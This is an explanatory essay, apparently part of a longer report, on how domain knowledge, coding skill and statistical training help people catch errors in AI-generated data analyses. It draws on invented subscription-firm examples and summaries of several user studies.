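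Years of experience with other software products might not have helped the consultant either. Domain knowledge includes knowledge of a field, which a person can take to another employer, and knowledge of one organisation's own definitions and habits, which may be of no use elsewhere. He lacked the second kind, which we can call local knowledge.

Field knowledge is enough to catch some definition errors. One BIRD question asks for the number of molecules "with double bonded oxygen". The benchmark's own query counts every molecule that contains an oxygen atom and a double bond, even if the double bond is between other atoms. It would count allyl alcohol, whose double bond joins two carbon atoms and whose oxygen has only single bonds. Any chemist could reject that reading. Both AI models that Xu and colleagues used as reviewers also rejected it and accepted only the reading in which the oxygen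 atom is part of the double bond.

A reviewer can't settle error B from a textbook, because each company decides whether to count trial users. Someone who has spent twenty years at other subscription businesses will know that trials often cause confusion and will ask about them, but won't know this firm's rule. A junior employee who read the firm's reporting handbook last week will know the rule if the handbook gives it, but otherwise may not think to ask. An AI model is more likely to be right about the chemistry than about the handbook's rules, so a human reviewer probably adds most by knowing the firm.

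### How lay reviewers did with emissions figures

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on climate reporting, gives an idea of how well people do without knowledge of the field. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform for paid tasks, to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually written the AI's suggestions by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong.

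Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 other emissions along its supply chain. Participants marked the claim as correct or incorrect. The bottom of every screen listed the rules for a correct value. For example, the value had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes, not a percentage. Participants had already gone through three screens of instructions and two worked examples.

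Each participant checked ten tables. The claims about the first three were either all correct or all wrong, to test the effect of first impressions. The researchers scored only the remaining seven claims, of which four were wrong and three were correct.

| What participants had to recognise | Share who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, for instance with two digits confused | 82% |
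| A figure taken from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definition rules | 31% |
| A correct figure that depended on how companies account for Scope 2 | 21% |

A person who knows nothing about emissions can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, and a wrong year by reading a column label. The figures that broke the rules were in the table and might have looked fine, but they measured the wrong thing. More than two thirds of participants accepted them.

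The correct figure in the last row came from a report by BlackBerry. To see that it was correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions on two bases. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues (2025), who compiled the dataset behind the experiment, explain the difference in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, while the market-based method uses those of the company's contracted suppliers. For example, if a company uses 1,000 megawatt-hours in a region where the grid emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 400 tonnes. If it has a contract to buy all its electricity from a wind farm, its market-based emissions could be zero, and either figure would be a legitimate answer to a question about its Scope 2 emissions.

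People without the relevant knowledge both miss errors and raise false alarms. Participants scored 31% on the hard item with a wrong figure, which most accepted, and 21% on the hard item with a correct figure, which most rejected. Both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing. Telling participants to be more suspicious might have raised the first score but would probably have lowered the second further.

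These percentages rest on very few tables. Only two had such low accuracy, BlackBerry's and one from the airline JetBlue, so the 31% probably comes from JetBlue's alone, and another table might have given a quite different figure. Inattention could also have contributed, since participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Beck and colleagues argue that it didn't, because people who were rushing would have done about equally badly on every table.

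The researchers chose the task partly because its rules were supposed to make subject knowledge unnecessary. They later acknowledged that the BlackBerry table required an understanding of the two bases, which their participants were unlikely to have. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of emissions specialists to test it. Specialists might have caught nearly all the definition errors, or only somewhat more than the lay participants did.

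### Sceptics of AI did better, and bonuses made little difference

Beck and colleagues had planned to compare people with different views of AI. A week before the task, they asked six survey questions about attitudes to AI and automation. Too few respondents returned for the task, so they admitted other people too, and had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants.

Among those 1,230, people more sceptical of AI judged the figures more accurately. They missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

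However, the mix of items favoured the sceptics. Four of the seven claims were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted everything 43%. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct figures would have scored 70% in the experiment, while a more suspicious reviewer who catches 80% and wrongly rejects 40% would have scored 71%. If only one figure in ten were wrong, the first reviewer would still score 70%, but the suspicious one would score 62%. The finding is therefore good evidence that sceptics miss fewer errors, but weaker evidence that they would be better at reviewing a system that is usually right.

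The researchers told half the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The bonus made no meaningful difference to accuracy, perhaps because it was too small or too unlikely to be worth the effort. But people who don't know that there are two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions can't work that out by trying harder, so a larger bonus might not have helped with the hardest items. The three opening claims had no clear effect on later judgments.

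Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a claim as incorrect. They rejected fewer claims than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other characteristics of the participants.

The study by Beck and colleagues can't show that attitude matters more than knowledge, because they did not measure anyone's expertise, either in emissions accounting or in data analysis. The abstract of the 2026 journal version calls attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and compares them with demographic factors. A short summary on co-author Stephanie Eckman's website makes a similar claim but leaves out the comparison, so a reader could easily conclude that attitude matters more than knowledge.

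### Can a written definition replace the knowledge?

Most participants accepted a figure that violated the rules, even though they had the rules available. This is weak evidence that written definitions don't help, because these definitions came in a few screens of instructions for a badly paid online task.

Beck, Steinberg and colleagues prepared people much better when they compiled the dataset. They recruited seven annotators with some connection to research but no knowledge of environmental accounting, and trained them in two meetings with practice work in between. The written definition had four rules and detailed instructions for special cases. Two annotators then independently checked the figures GPT-4 had extracted from each of 139 company reports, and they could ask for an expert whenever something was unclear.

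For 83 of the reports, or 60%, the two annotators agreed on everything and neither asked for help. The team accepted those results without expert review, so nobody would have noticed if both annotators had misunderstood a rule in the same way. Some of the agreement may also have been easy, since about half the reports contained no usable emissions data, according to LMU Munich's *New Benchmark Dataset for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025). The 60% therefore measures how much expert time the written rules saved, not the share of errors caught.

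The remaining 56 reports went to four specialists in environmental accounting, economics or finance, who worked in two pairs. The pairs agreed completely on 28 reports. For the other 28, all four specialists had to meet to discuss their differences, and they resolved them all. All 56 reports had already caused trouble, so specialists would presumably agree more often on ordinary ones. Even so, people with field knowledge and the written rules often read the same report differently.

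The standard for emissions accounting is partly responsible, because it lets companies choose among several methods. Beck, Steinberg and colleagues cite a comparison of seven data providers' emissions figures for the same companies. The providers' figures correlated at between 0.93 and 0.99 for Scope 1 emissions, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but at as low as 0.22 for Scope 3.

One firm's definitions are easier to write down than the judgment of a whole field. A firm can define a customer in one sentence: "A customer is an account with a paid subscription at the end of the month; free trials do not count." An AI system that has this sentence can apply it directly, which would prevent error B without relying on a reviewer to notice it. Xu and colleagues point out that central definitions settle only the choices their writers foresaw, usually a formula and what to count. Those definitions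 leave open the choices that come up in a particular request, such as which rows belong in a ratio.

A definition can also go out of date. Suppose the firm had instead defined a customer as an account that made a payment during the month, which worked while everyone paid monthly. In January it introduces a yearly plan, and 8,000 customers switch to it and pay for the whole year at once. They make no payment in February, so the customer count falls from 40,000 to 32,000 although nobody has left. If the finance department spreads the yearly payments over twelve months and the price per month is the same, revenue stays at 1,200,000 euros. Revenue per customer becomes 1,200,000 / 32,000 = 37.50 euros, just inside the range that the insider accepts. The AI system has followed the written definition exactly, so a programmer who compares the code with the definition will find that they match. To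 catch the error, someone has to know about the yearly plan and realise that the definition predates it.

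## What do coding and statistical skill catch that domain knowledge cannot?

Even if the AI system follows the subscription firm's agreed, up-to-date written definition of a customer, its answer can contain a procedure error. The manager's plausibility check catches only large procedure errors, such as error A.

Here are four that leave a believable result, with invented numbers.

| Procedure error | Wrong result | Right result | Check that exposes it |
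|---|---|---|---|
| A join duplicates the payments of the 3% of customers who have two addresses | 30.90 euros per customer | 30.00 euros | Count the rows before and after the join |
| A filter that should exclude only students also drops customers whose plan is blank | 32.73 euros per customer | 31.67 euros | Account for every row that the filter removes |
| The same customers appear in a model's training data and its test data | 84% accuracy | 76% accuracy | Keep all of a customer's rows together and test again |
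| Error C: a test treats each monthly payment as a separate customer | Plans differ by 0.50 euros, ±0.20 | 0.50 euros, ±0.70 | Compare the test's sample size with the number of customers |

### Lost and duplicated rows

Each payment belongs to one customer, so joining payments to addresses should not change the number of rows. If 40,000 rows become 41,200, the join has duplicated some payments. A reviewer who reads SQL can find the join, guess which table might list a customer twice, and run the count in a minute. Someone who doesn't read SQL could ask the AI system for the same two numbers, but would first have to know that joins can multiply rows.

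The manager has one way to find this error without code, which is to compare the revenue it implies with the finance department's total. The wrong answer implies 40,000 × 30.90 = 1,236,000 euros, but the department's total is 1,200,000. This check works only for quantities that somebody else has already added up, and the manager may attribute the 3% gap to refunds or late payments.

Row counts can mislead too, because many joins drop rows that have no match. If 1,200 customers have two addresses and another 1,200 have none, joining 40,000 payments to the address table can still return 40,000 rows, with 1,200 payments missing and 1,200 appearing twice. Counting distinct payment numbers reveals the problem, because it gives only 38,800, but a reviewer needs some experience with databases to think of that check.

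In SQL, a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false, and a filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose the manager asks for revenue per customer without the student plan, and the AI system filters for plans that differ from "student". The faulty filter removes the 4,000 students, who pay 15 euros each, as intended. It also removes 3,000 long-standing customers who pay an old price of 20 euros and whose plan is blank because they joined before the plans had names. The query therefore returns 1,080,000 / 33,000 = 32.73 euros instead of the correct 1,140,000 / 36,000 = 31.67 euros.

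The condition looks like a faithful translation of the request, so finding the fault takes a programmer who remembers the rule. Judging whether the fault matters takes statistical skill. If the blanks were random, dropping those customers would hardly change the average, but here it distorts the average because customers with a blank plan pay less. A long-serving employee could explain at once who those 3,000 customers are, but only after someone has noticed that they are missing.

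### Faults that a good programmer can overlook

Suppose the manager wants a model that predicts which new customers will cancel in their first year. A model can memorise its training data, so analysts test its accuracy on data left out of training. The firm's records contain several monthly rows for each past customer. If the AI system puts a random fifth of the rows in the test data, most customers in the test data will also have rows in the training data. The model can then match a customer's postcode and sign-up date to an outcome it memorised. This raises its measured accuracy to 84%, when its accuracy for new customers is only 76%.

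This is another form of leakage, and it is harder to spot than the one in Ma and colleagues' study because an accuracy of 84% doesn't look suspicious. The code that splits the rows is also standard, so a programmer who has never built a predictive model could read it and approve it. To see the fault, a reviewer has to ask what situation the test is meant to imitate, which is a statistical question. The reviewer then needs coding skill to split the data by customer and rerun the test.

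Some leaks also take local knowledge to find. A column called "reason for last contact" reveals who cancelled if staff fill it in when a customer rings to cancel. A statistician knows to ask whether each column would have been available at the time of the prediction, but the person who knows the answer may be a customer service employee who has no reason to mention it unasked.

Error C is almost purely statistical. The code runs a well-known test on the right two columns, and a programmer could check every line without finding a mistake. The test's output shows twelve times as many observations as there are customers, but this clue helps only a reviewer who knows that the test assumes independent observations.

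If two plans don't differ, a sound test with the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors still reports a difference in 5% of comparisons. When the standard error is too small by a factor of √12, a difference needs to exceed only 1.96 / √12 = 0.57 true standard errors, which happens by chance 57% of the time. A reviewer can check for this without knowing the formula by randomly dividing customers on the same plan into two groups, running the AI's test, and repeating this a few hundred times. If the test finds a difference in half the trials, it is faulty.

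The factor is smaller if customers pay different amounts from month to month. With m payments per customer and a correlation of ρ between payments by the same customer, the true standard error is √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) times the reported one. For twelve payments and a correlation of 0.5, that is √6.5, or about 2.5. The margin in error C would then be ±0.51 instead of ±0.20, which is still just wide enough to allow for no difference between the plans.

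A company can avoid depending on the reviewer here by leaving the calculation to ordinary statistical software. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach at Meta, where AI agents help with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product. The agents investigate anomalies and faulty configurations, but the statistics are still based on fixed software. Even so, the researchers were surprised to find that an agent's helpfulness threatened statistical validity.

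### What the BCG experiment found about coders and statistics graduates

Knowing a check exists doesn't mean a person will use it on an AI's work. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, offers some evidence from a large experiment in spring 2024. The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the results are best read as history. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) were randomly divided into two groups. One group had ChatGPT and brief training in using it for technical problems. The other had training in web searches and sites such as Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The analysis covers the 487 consultants who submitted work on both assigned tasks. As a benchmark, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

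In the statistics task, participants had to find the errors in a plan, presented as possible AI output, for a model that predicts whether a couple will take out a mortgage. They also had to interpret plots, choose methods for classifying data points and work out probabilities in a story about a missing delivery truck. The researchers designed the questions so that ChatGPT would get them wrong on its own, and told participants not to paste the questions into it.

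| Points below the data scientists | With ChatGPT | Without ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole statistics task | 12 | 32 |
| Whole task, consultants who could already code | 5 | 21 |
| Finding errors in statistical reasoning | about 3 | 42 |
| Questions about plots and classifiers | about 19 | 38 |
| Questions about probability | about 15 | 22 |

The overall score combines error-checking with different kinds of questions. On error-checking alone, consultants without ChatGPT did worst, and those with it came close to the data scientists. So people with little technical training can find statistical errors if they have an AI to consult and know that there are errors to find. A manager who receives a tidy answer to a business question usually doesn't know whether there are any. The result also comes from a single problem, and the estimated benefit of ChatGPT has a margin of error of about 16 points.

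Among consultants without ChatGPT, those who could code scored 24 points higher on the statistics task than those who had never coded. By rough comparison, a degree in statistics, economics, mathematics or data science made a difference of only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. With ChatGPT, the coders' lead shrank to about 8 points.

Coding predicted the statistics score better than a quantitative degree did, which seems odd. In its account of the experiment, BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts that they can check and correct. Or perhaps consultants who code work with data more often, while some of the graduates have forgotten what they learned. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants with some experience of prediction scored 12 points higher, or 7 points higher after accounting for coding. That fits the idea that practice matters more than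 a qualification, but it can't settle the question, because consultants rated their own coding and the researchers could not randomly assign coding backgrounds as they did access to ChatGPT. People who learn to code may already have been better at such problems.

The word "nontechnical" also makes the consultants sound more like the firm's sales manager than they were. BCG points out that many of them clean data with no-code tools, so they knew what a correct output should look like. The experiment also did not vary knowledge of mortgages or of football, the subject of another task, so it can't show whether domain knowledge would have helped more.

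A separate coding task shows how easily an analysis can be mostly right and still give a wrong answer. Consultants had to clean two sales tables, deal with missing values and duplicates, join the tables and name the five customers with the highest average. With ChatGPT, their score for correct steps was only 14 points below the data scientists'. They were about 8 points behind on joining and filtering and 20 points behind on missing values and duplicates. But only five of the 167 who submitted the task with ChatGPT got everything right, and nobody without ChatGPT did. The 90-minute limit probably explains some of the errors. Still, a manager could not have told from the list of five customers alone that a step had gone wrong.

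Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better than the other group, even on topics related to the tasks they had just done. Ninety minutes is a short time to learn, and nobody had told them there would be a test, but the finding gives a company little reason to expect that managers will learn these checks just by using an AI system. The ChatGPT users also became more confident that GPT-4 could solve problems it could not solve, by 5 to 10 percentage points per problem.

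There seems to be no published replication with a newer model. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), which tested models up to GPT-5.2, concludes that even the best needed human oversight, though its sample was too small for statistical comparisons between models. It did not test which people are good at that oversight.

### When the chatbot gets the statistics wrong

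ChatGPT helped the BCG consultants find errors in somebody else's plan. A person who doesn't know statistics is in a weaker position when the error is in the chatbot's own explanation. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* by planting factual errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics.

*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) is the university's summary of a study in which 177 college students and adult learners worked through practice problems with a chatbot. They could use an online textbook and search engines, and every answer had a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus promised for reports. Learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. On the problems affected by errors, their average accuracy was 25 to 30%, compared with 60 to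 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Learners who knew less statistics to begin with had a larger drop in accuracy. The interviews suggest this is because some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That is a reasonable way to save effort for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner notices no conflict and so never opens the textbook. The manager in the subscription firm has the same problem with error C, because nothing the manager knows conflicts with the statement that "the difference between the plans is statistically significant."

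The participants were learners answering practice problems, and the study was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The summary also reports the effect of prior knowledge on practice accuracy but not on the detection rate, so we can't say how many more errors a trained statistician would have reported.

Chatbot design can help a little. A follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that people detected more errors of logic when the chatbot gave shorter answers, although they didn't consult other sources more often. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, people adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

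### Why being able to read a query was not enough

People who know SQL should be able to check SQL that an AI has written. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) tested 20 such people, a mix of working analysts and graduate students. Ten used a commercial interface based on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the spring of 2025, which turned their questions into SQL that they could read, edit and run. The other ten wrote SQL by hand in an ordinary editor. Both groups were given the same 12 questions from BIRD, a set of test questions that Xu and colleagues also used.

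Participants using the AI interface answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.08). The plausible range for the difference runs from 39 points worse with the AI to 2 points better. The interface timed out on 11 of one participant's 12 questions, and excluding that session raises the AI group's accuracy to 50%. The AI group took about 31% less time per question, so both groups produced between four and five correct answers an hour.

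The sample is too small to conclude that the AI made people less accurate. But participants in both groups submitted many wrong queries, even though they could read every one. More than half of the wrong answers (34 of 65 with the AI and 26 of 43 without it) came from queries that ran without error messages and returned a plausible result. People who knew the language accepted these silent errors, including in code they had written themselves.

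One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the AI interface submitted a query that looked for the letters "adam" anywhere in the name. It returned 39 instead of the correct 21 because it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams. Anyone who knows basic SQL can say what the query does, but a quick reader will agree that it finds authors named Adam. Noticing the error requires thinking about what else is in the column. Someone who knew no SQL could have seen the error in a list of the 39 names.

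A reviewer can learn what the computer did by reading a query, but still has to compare that with the question and the data. Writing a query by hand requires some of this comparison. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable recordings of 11 participants thinking aloud. The seven who wrote their own SQL explored the tables before writing. Two of the four who used the AI interface checked column names mainly after the query had appeared. This may explain part of the gap in accuracy, but four people are too few to establish that.

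Participants' sense of success was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In the AI group, 10 of the 23 recorded tasks on which someone voiced satisfaction ended in a wrong answer, as did 26 of 75 among those writing by hand. Some of those remarks were about an intermediate step, not the final answer. Confusion was more informative, since people in both groups solved fewer of the tasks on which they sounded confused.

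The study's conditions differed from ordinary work in ways that could have skewed the results in either direction. Every question came with a hint that named the relevant columns and operations, which made definition errors less likely. Participants were freelancers who were paid a flat $100 regardless of performance and had no experience with the databases. An analyst checking a familiar sales table before a board meeting would probably be more careful. All participants knew SQL, so the study doesn't measure how much the ability to read a query helps. It shows only that this ability is not enough. Similarly, spreadsheet experts in an older experiment did no better than others at finding formula errors.

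Tools for explaining queries have had mixed success. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes an experiment in which 26 people, from SQL novices to experienced users, looked for and repaired errors in model-written queries. Some edited the SQL directly, and others had step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a chat. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's review, none of these aids significantly improved accuracy or speed overall, although non-experts found the step-by-step explanations more useful than experts did. They also describe a later tool, SQLucid, which combines plain-language explanations with highlighting and direct editing. Its users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for two older tools, and the gap between novices and experts narrowed. A good explanation can apparently replace some of the SQL knowledge a reviewer would otherwise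 need.

### People check what they are used to checking

In the study by Gu and colleagues, participants could look at the AI's code, its written explanation and the data tables at each stage. Their choices partly reflected their backgrounds. People who had worked with large datasets often went to the tables. Two software engineers preferred the code. One compared the task to a code review, and the other said, "as a developer, just let me look at the code."

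Some errors are easier to see in the code, and others in the table. A code reader has a good chance of seeing the faulty filter in the subscription example, but someone scrolling through the filtered table won't see the 3,000 missing customers. The extra surnames in the count of Adams are easier to see in the table. A reviewer who checks only one may miss an error they would have recognised in the other.

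Several participants who didn't know Python could still follow the analysis because they had used SQL or Visual Basic, the language for automating Excel. Their understanding of filtering, grouping and joining carried over. The strategist who thought 2,800 flights was a lot, for example, worked out in another task how they would have solved the problem in SQL, then compared those steps with the AI's explanation and the comments in its code. Participants who couldn't follow the code were less sure of their judgment, and some relied on the written explanation instead. One went back to the original data because they couldn't tell whether the AI had produced the intermediate tables correctly.

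Some useful checks came from people who worked mostly in spreadsheets. A finance manager wanted to check whether a column of percentages added up to 100, which was a good test because the AI had calculated them in the wrong direction. A program manager with a background in finance and accounting compared the number of rows in a joined table of films, actors and directors with a quick mental estimate, and noticed that they didn't match. The same check exposes duplicated payments in the subscription firm, but here the AI's analysis was correct. A film with several actors should take up several rows in such a table, which may be why the numbers differed. Using this check well therefore takes enough technical skill to know how many rows a join should produce.

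## How well do domain professionals without technical training catch an AI's errors?

Virk and Liu more directly tested people like the spreadsheet users in Gu and colleagues' study. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find the flaws in eight AI analyses of marketing data. All ten had a degree and used marketing data at work at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science.

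Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, produced the analyses. It rewrote its code until it ran without an error message, then explained its methods and results in plain language. Virk and Liu corrected any explanation that didn't match the code and showed participants only the explanations, so participants had to judge whether the approach made sense, not whether the AI had programmed it correctly. The data covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at an invented TV company, and the tasks were broad questions that a manager might ask, such as how discounts affect sales.

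The researchers encouraged participants to be suspicious. A highlighted note in every task warned that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three best reviewers would earn a $6 bonus on top of the $8 everyone received.

### Half of them noticed the easiest flaw

Participants didn't find any of the flaws consistently. All ten missed some that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning that they could lead to a bad decision if unnoticed.

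| What the AI did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Tested only a price of $1,000 when asked about prices from $800 to $1,200 | 5 of 10 |
| Explained sudden sales peaks without considering the season | Fewer than half |
| Suggested new variables for predicting sales but left out useful ones | None |
| Looked for the best marketing plan only within past ranges of spending and other inputs | None |

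These figures are very rough because they come from only ten people. If none of the ten notice a flaw, the true detection rate could still be as high as 31%. For the price flaw, it could be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

Readers can find the price flaw without special knowledge, just by comparing the question with what the AI did. Finding the seasonal flaw takes domain knowledge that nearly everyone in marketing has. Most participants still missed the seasonal flaw, which is the study's most worrying result for anyone who relies on business knowledge to catch errors.

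The last row is more debatable. Virk and Liu argue that spending more than ever before is an obvious strategy to consider. But the request was for "reasonable ranges", and in an earlier task the AI had preferred a random forest, a model that predicts by averaging past outcomes. Such a model has no basis for predicting sales at spending levels outside its training data. Many data scientists would defend the AI's choice, so it's hard to blame ten marketing professionals for accepting it.

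Some of the comments show how a technical presentation can keep readers from using what they know. One analysis compared two prediction models and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared prediction errors, so it can't be compared directly with a sales figure. Its square root, about 11,573, is roughly the size of a typical error in the units of the sales data. A manager who knows the company's normal weekly sales could say at once whether an error that size is acceptable. A marketing associate who saw the squared figure found no obvious deficiency in the method, while a chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

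Participants also objected to sound work. For example, a real estate manager wanted the AI to use more data for testing the model than for training it, which would have left the model with less to learn from. Virk and Liu don't report how often participants made such mistaken objections.

### Most of the flaws they found were technical

Of the 79 flaws that participants identified, Virk and Liu label 72.2% as technical, 33.3% as domain-related and 40.7% as needing neither kind of knowledge. The shares add up to more than 100% because a flaw can have several labels. For example, a careful reader can object to the mean squared error because they know a better measure or because the number is impossible to interpret.

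These figures are shares of the flaws found, not detection rates, so they don't show that marketing people are better at finding technical flaws than marketing flaws. Suppose a set of analyses contains 40 technical flaws and 10 domain flaws, and reviewers find 20 of the technical flaws and 8 of the domain flaws. Technical flaws then make up 71% of what they found, even though they caught a larger share of the domain flaws (80%) than of the technical flaws (50%).

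The study probably contained more technical flaws than domain flaws. Virk and Liu publish one example for each of the eight tasks. Six have the technical label, which is close to the 72.2% among the flaws found. Five have the domain label, compared with a third of the flaws found. This could mean that participants did worse on domain flaws, but Virk and Liu chose the examples as illustrations, which may not represent the full list. The full list also includes flaws that the researchers added because a participant had pointed them out, so at least one participant found each of those.

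No whole number of flaws is 33.3% of 79, but all three shares fit a total of 54 (39, 18 and 22 flaws). Perhaps participants made 79 valid comments about 54 different flaws, though Virk and Liu don't say so. If so, an average of about 1.5 of the ten participants caught each flaw that anyone found, a detection rate of roughly 15%. Counting the flaws that everyone missed would lower the rate further. This fits Virk and Liu's remark that many of the flaws were flagged by only one participant.

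### A clearer layout helped with one flaw

In a second survey, Virk and Liu tried to make the AI's decisions easier to question. They recruited 18 new participants and generated new answers to the same eight tasks. This time, the explanations set out the AI's method as separate steps. For half the tasks, each participant also saw two alternatives to each step, such as another type of model and its advantages.

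Setting out the steps substantially improved detection of only one flaw, the single tested price. Eight of nine people noticed it with the stepwise layout, compared with five of ten who read ordinary paragraphs in the first survey. With samples this small, a gap like this would arise by chance about 14% of the time. It was also the largest improvement among many flaws, so some of it is probably luck. When alternatives were added to the steps, only four of nine people noticed the flaw.

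Participants found the most flaws on Tasks 1, 3, 5 and 7 when they had the alternatives, but did better without them on Tasks 2, 4 and 8. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have encouraged critical thinking in the first group of tasks, even though the flaws people found there had little to do with the alternatives, and that they were too technical in the second group.

A simpler explanation may be that one group of nine participants were better reviewers. Participants alternated between the two formats. If they switched after each task, the nine who saw alternatives on the odd-numbered tasks saw only the steps on the even-numbered ones, and the better results on all seven tasks came from these same nine people. Virk and Liu did find that some participants were much better than others at judging the alternatives, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the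 difference.

Many participants said they would prefer charts and concrete results to descriptions of statistical methods, and Virk and Liu recommend providing more charts and results. A plot of weekly sales might well have reminded someone of the holidays. But charts can also make people trust an analysis too easily. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) studied people with little experience of making charts as they created them with ChatGPT. Eight participants seemed to trust the results because the charts looked clear, even when there were design flaws they didn't recognise. The researchers saw only three attempts to verify the data.

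### Having knowledge and using it

Virk and Liu conclude that business professionals have trouble applying what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. They argue that a lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain the missed flaws, because many required none to spot. They also consider overconfidence an unlikely explanation, because the study warned participants, directly told them to look for mistakes and offered them a chance of extra money.

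Psychologists have studied a similar failure called the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* summarises the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be distorted. People still gave the expected answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions, even though they knew enough to reject them. When the researchers moved the wrong name to the start of a sentence and asked whether the sentence was true, the figure fell to 26.5%. Presentation can therefore greatly affect whether people notice an error, which makes it more believable that the stepwise layout helped with the price flaw.

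Experts are less prone to this. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, such as one that asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil. (They were searching for gold.) Students missed fewer errors in their own field than in the other, but they still missed some, even when the researchers had bolded and underlined the wrong words.

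These experiments support half of Virk and Liu's explanation. People do fail to use knowledge they have. But the Moses questions are one sentence long and contain nothing technical, so an unfamiliar technical setting isn't necessary for the failure. Such a setting might make the failure more common, but testing that would require an experiment that presents the same flaw in technical and non-technical language.

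Researchers studying the Moses illusion also check whether each participant knew the relevant fact, which Virk and Liu did not do. It's safe to assume that marketing professionals know about holiday sales, but they may not all know how to account for the delayed effect of advertising, another of the flaws. Asking each participant afterwards what usually causes sales peaks would have separated those who didn't know from those who knew but didn't think of it.

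Low effort may also explain the missed flaws. The ten participants received an average bonus of $1.80 each for reviewing eight analyses, and Virk and Liu say that some people seemed to lack the interest to engage with the methods. A warning and a small bonus reduce the chance that people missed flaws because they trusted the AI, but they don't guarantee that anyone read closely.

### Are omissions harder to see?

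Two of the clearest failures, the seasonal effect and the missing variables, are omissions. Virk and Liu noticed that participants flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements. If omissions are harder to find in any setting, the technical language may not have been the main problem.

Ma and colleagues also asked the professionals who built models of employee turnover to review a plan and a notebook supposedly produced by an AI agent. The analysis covered how employees adopt Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it goes along with more meetings and email. Participants worked without AI help. The researchers had planted eight flaws, including the seven listed below.

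| Planted flaw | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Removed everyone who never used Copilot, which makes an adoption rate impossible to calculate | 14 of 20 |
| Measured adoption by active days alone, ignoring two other measures in the data | 12 of 20 |
| Compared departments but not levels of seniority | 12 of 20 |
| Used an arbitrary cut-off for correlations, then read a correlation as a cause | 5 of 20 |
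| Let a chart's scale make near-zero correlations look very different | 3 of 20 |
| Described a cleaning step that the code did not perform | 0 of 20 |
| Never stated that the correlations were practically zero | 0 of 20 |

More than half of the participants noticed the second and third flaws, which are omissions. They had a list of the relevant columns in the data, so they could see which ones the AI had left out. Nobody noticed the last flaw, which is also an omission. The correlations were on the page, at about −0.005, but the text beneath them only explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean. Nobody noticed the missing cleaning step either, although the text claimed that the AI had done it. To find either flaw, a reader has to compare the text with the code or the results. Ma and colleagues think this made the flaws hard to find, which fits the pattern better than a simple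 division between omissions and stated mistakes.

The same experiment weakly supports the idea that a technical setting makes errors harder to catch. Five of the flaws appeared both in the plan, which was ordinary text, and in the notebook, which contained code and output. Participants pointed them out 39 times in the plan and 28 times in the notebook. But they all reviewed the plan first, so some may not have wanted to repeat themselves.

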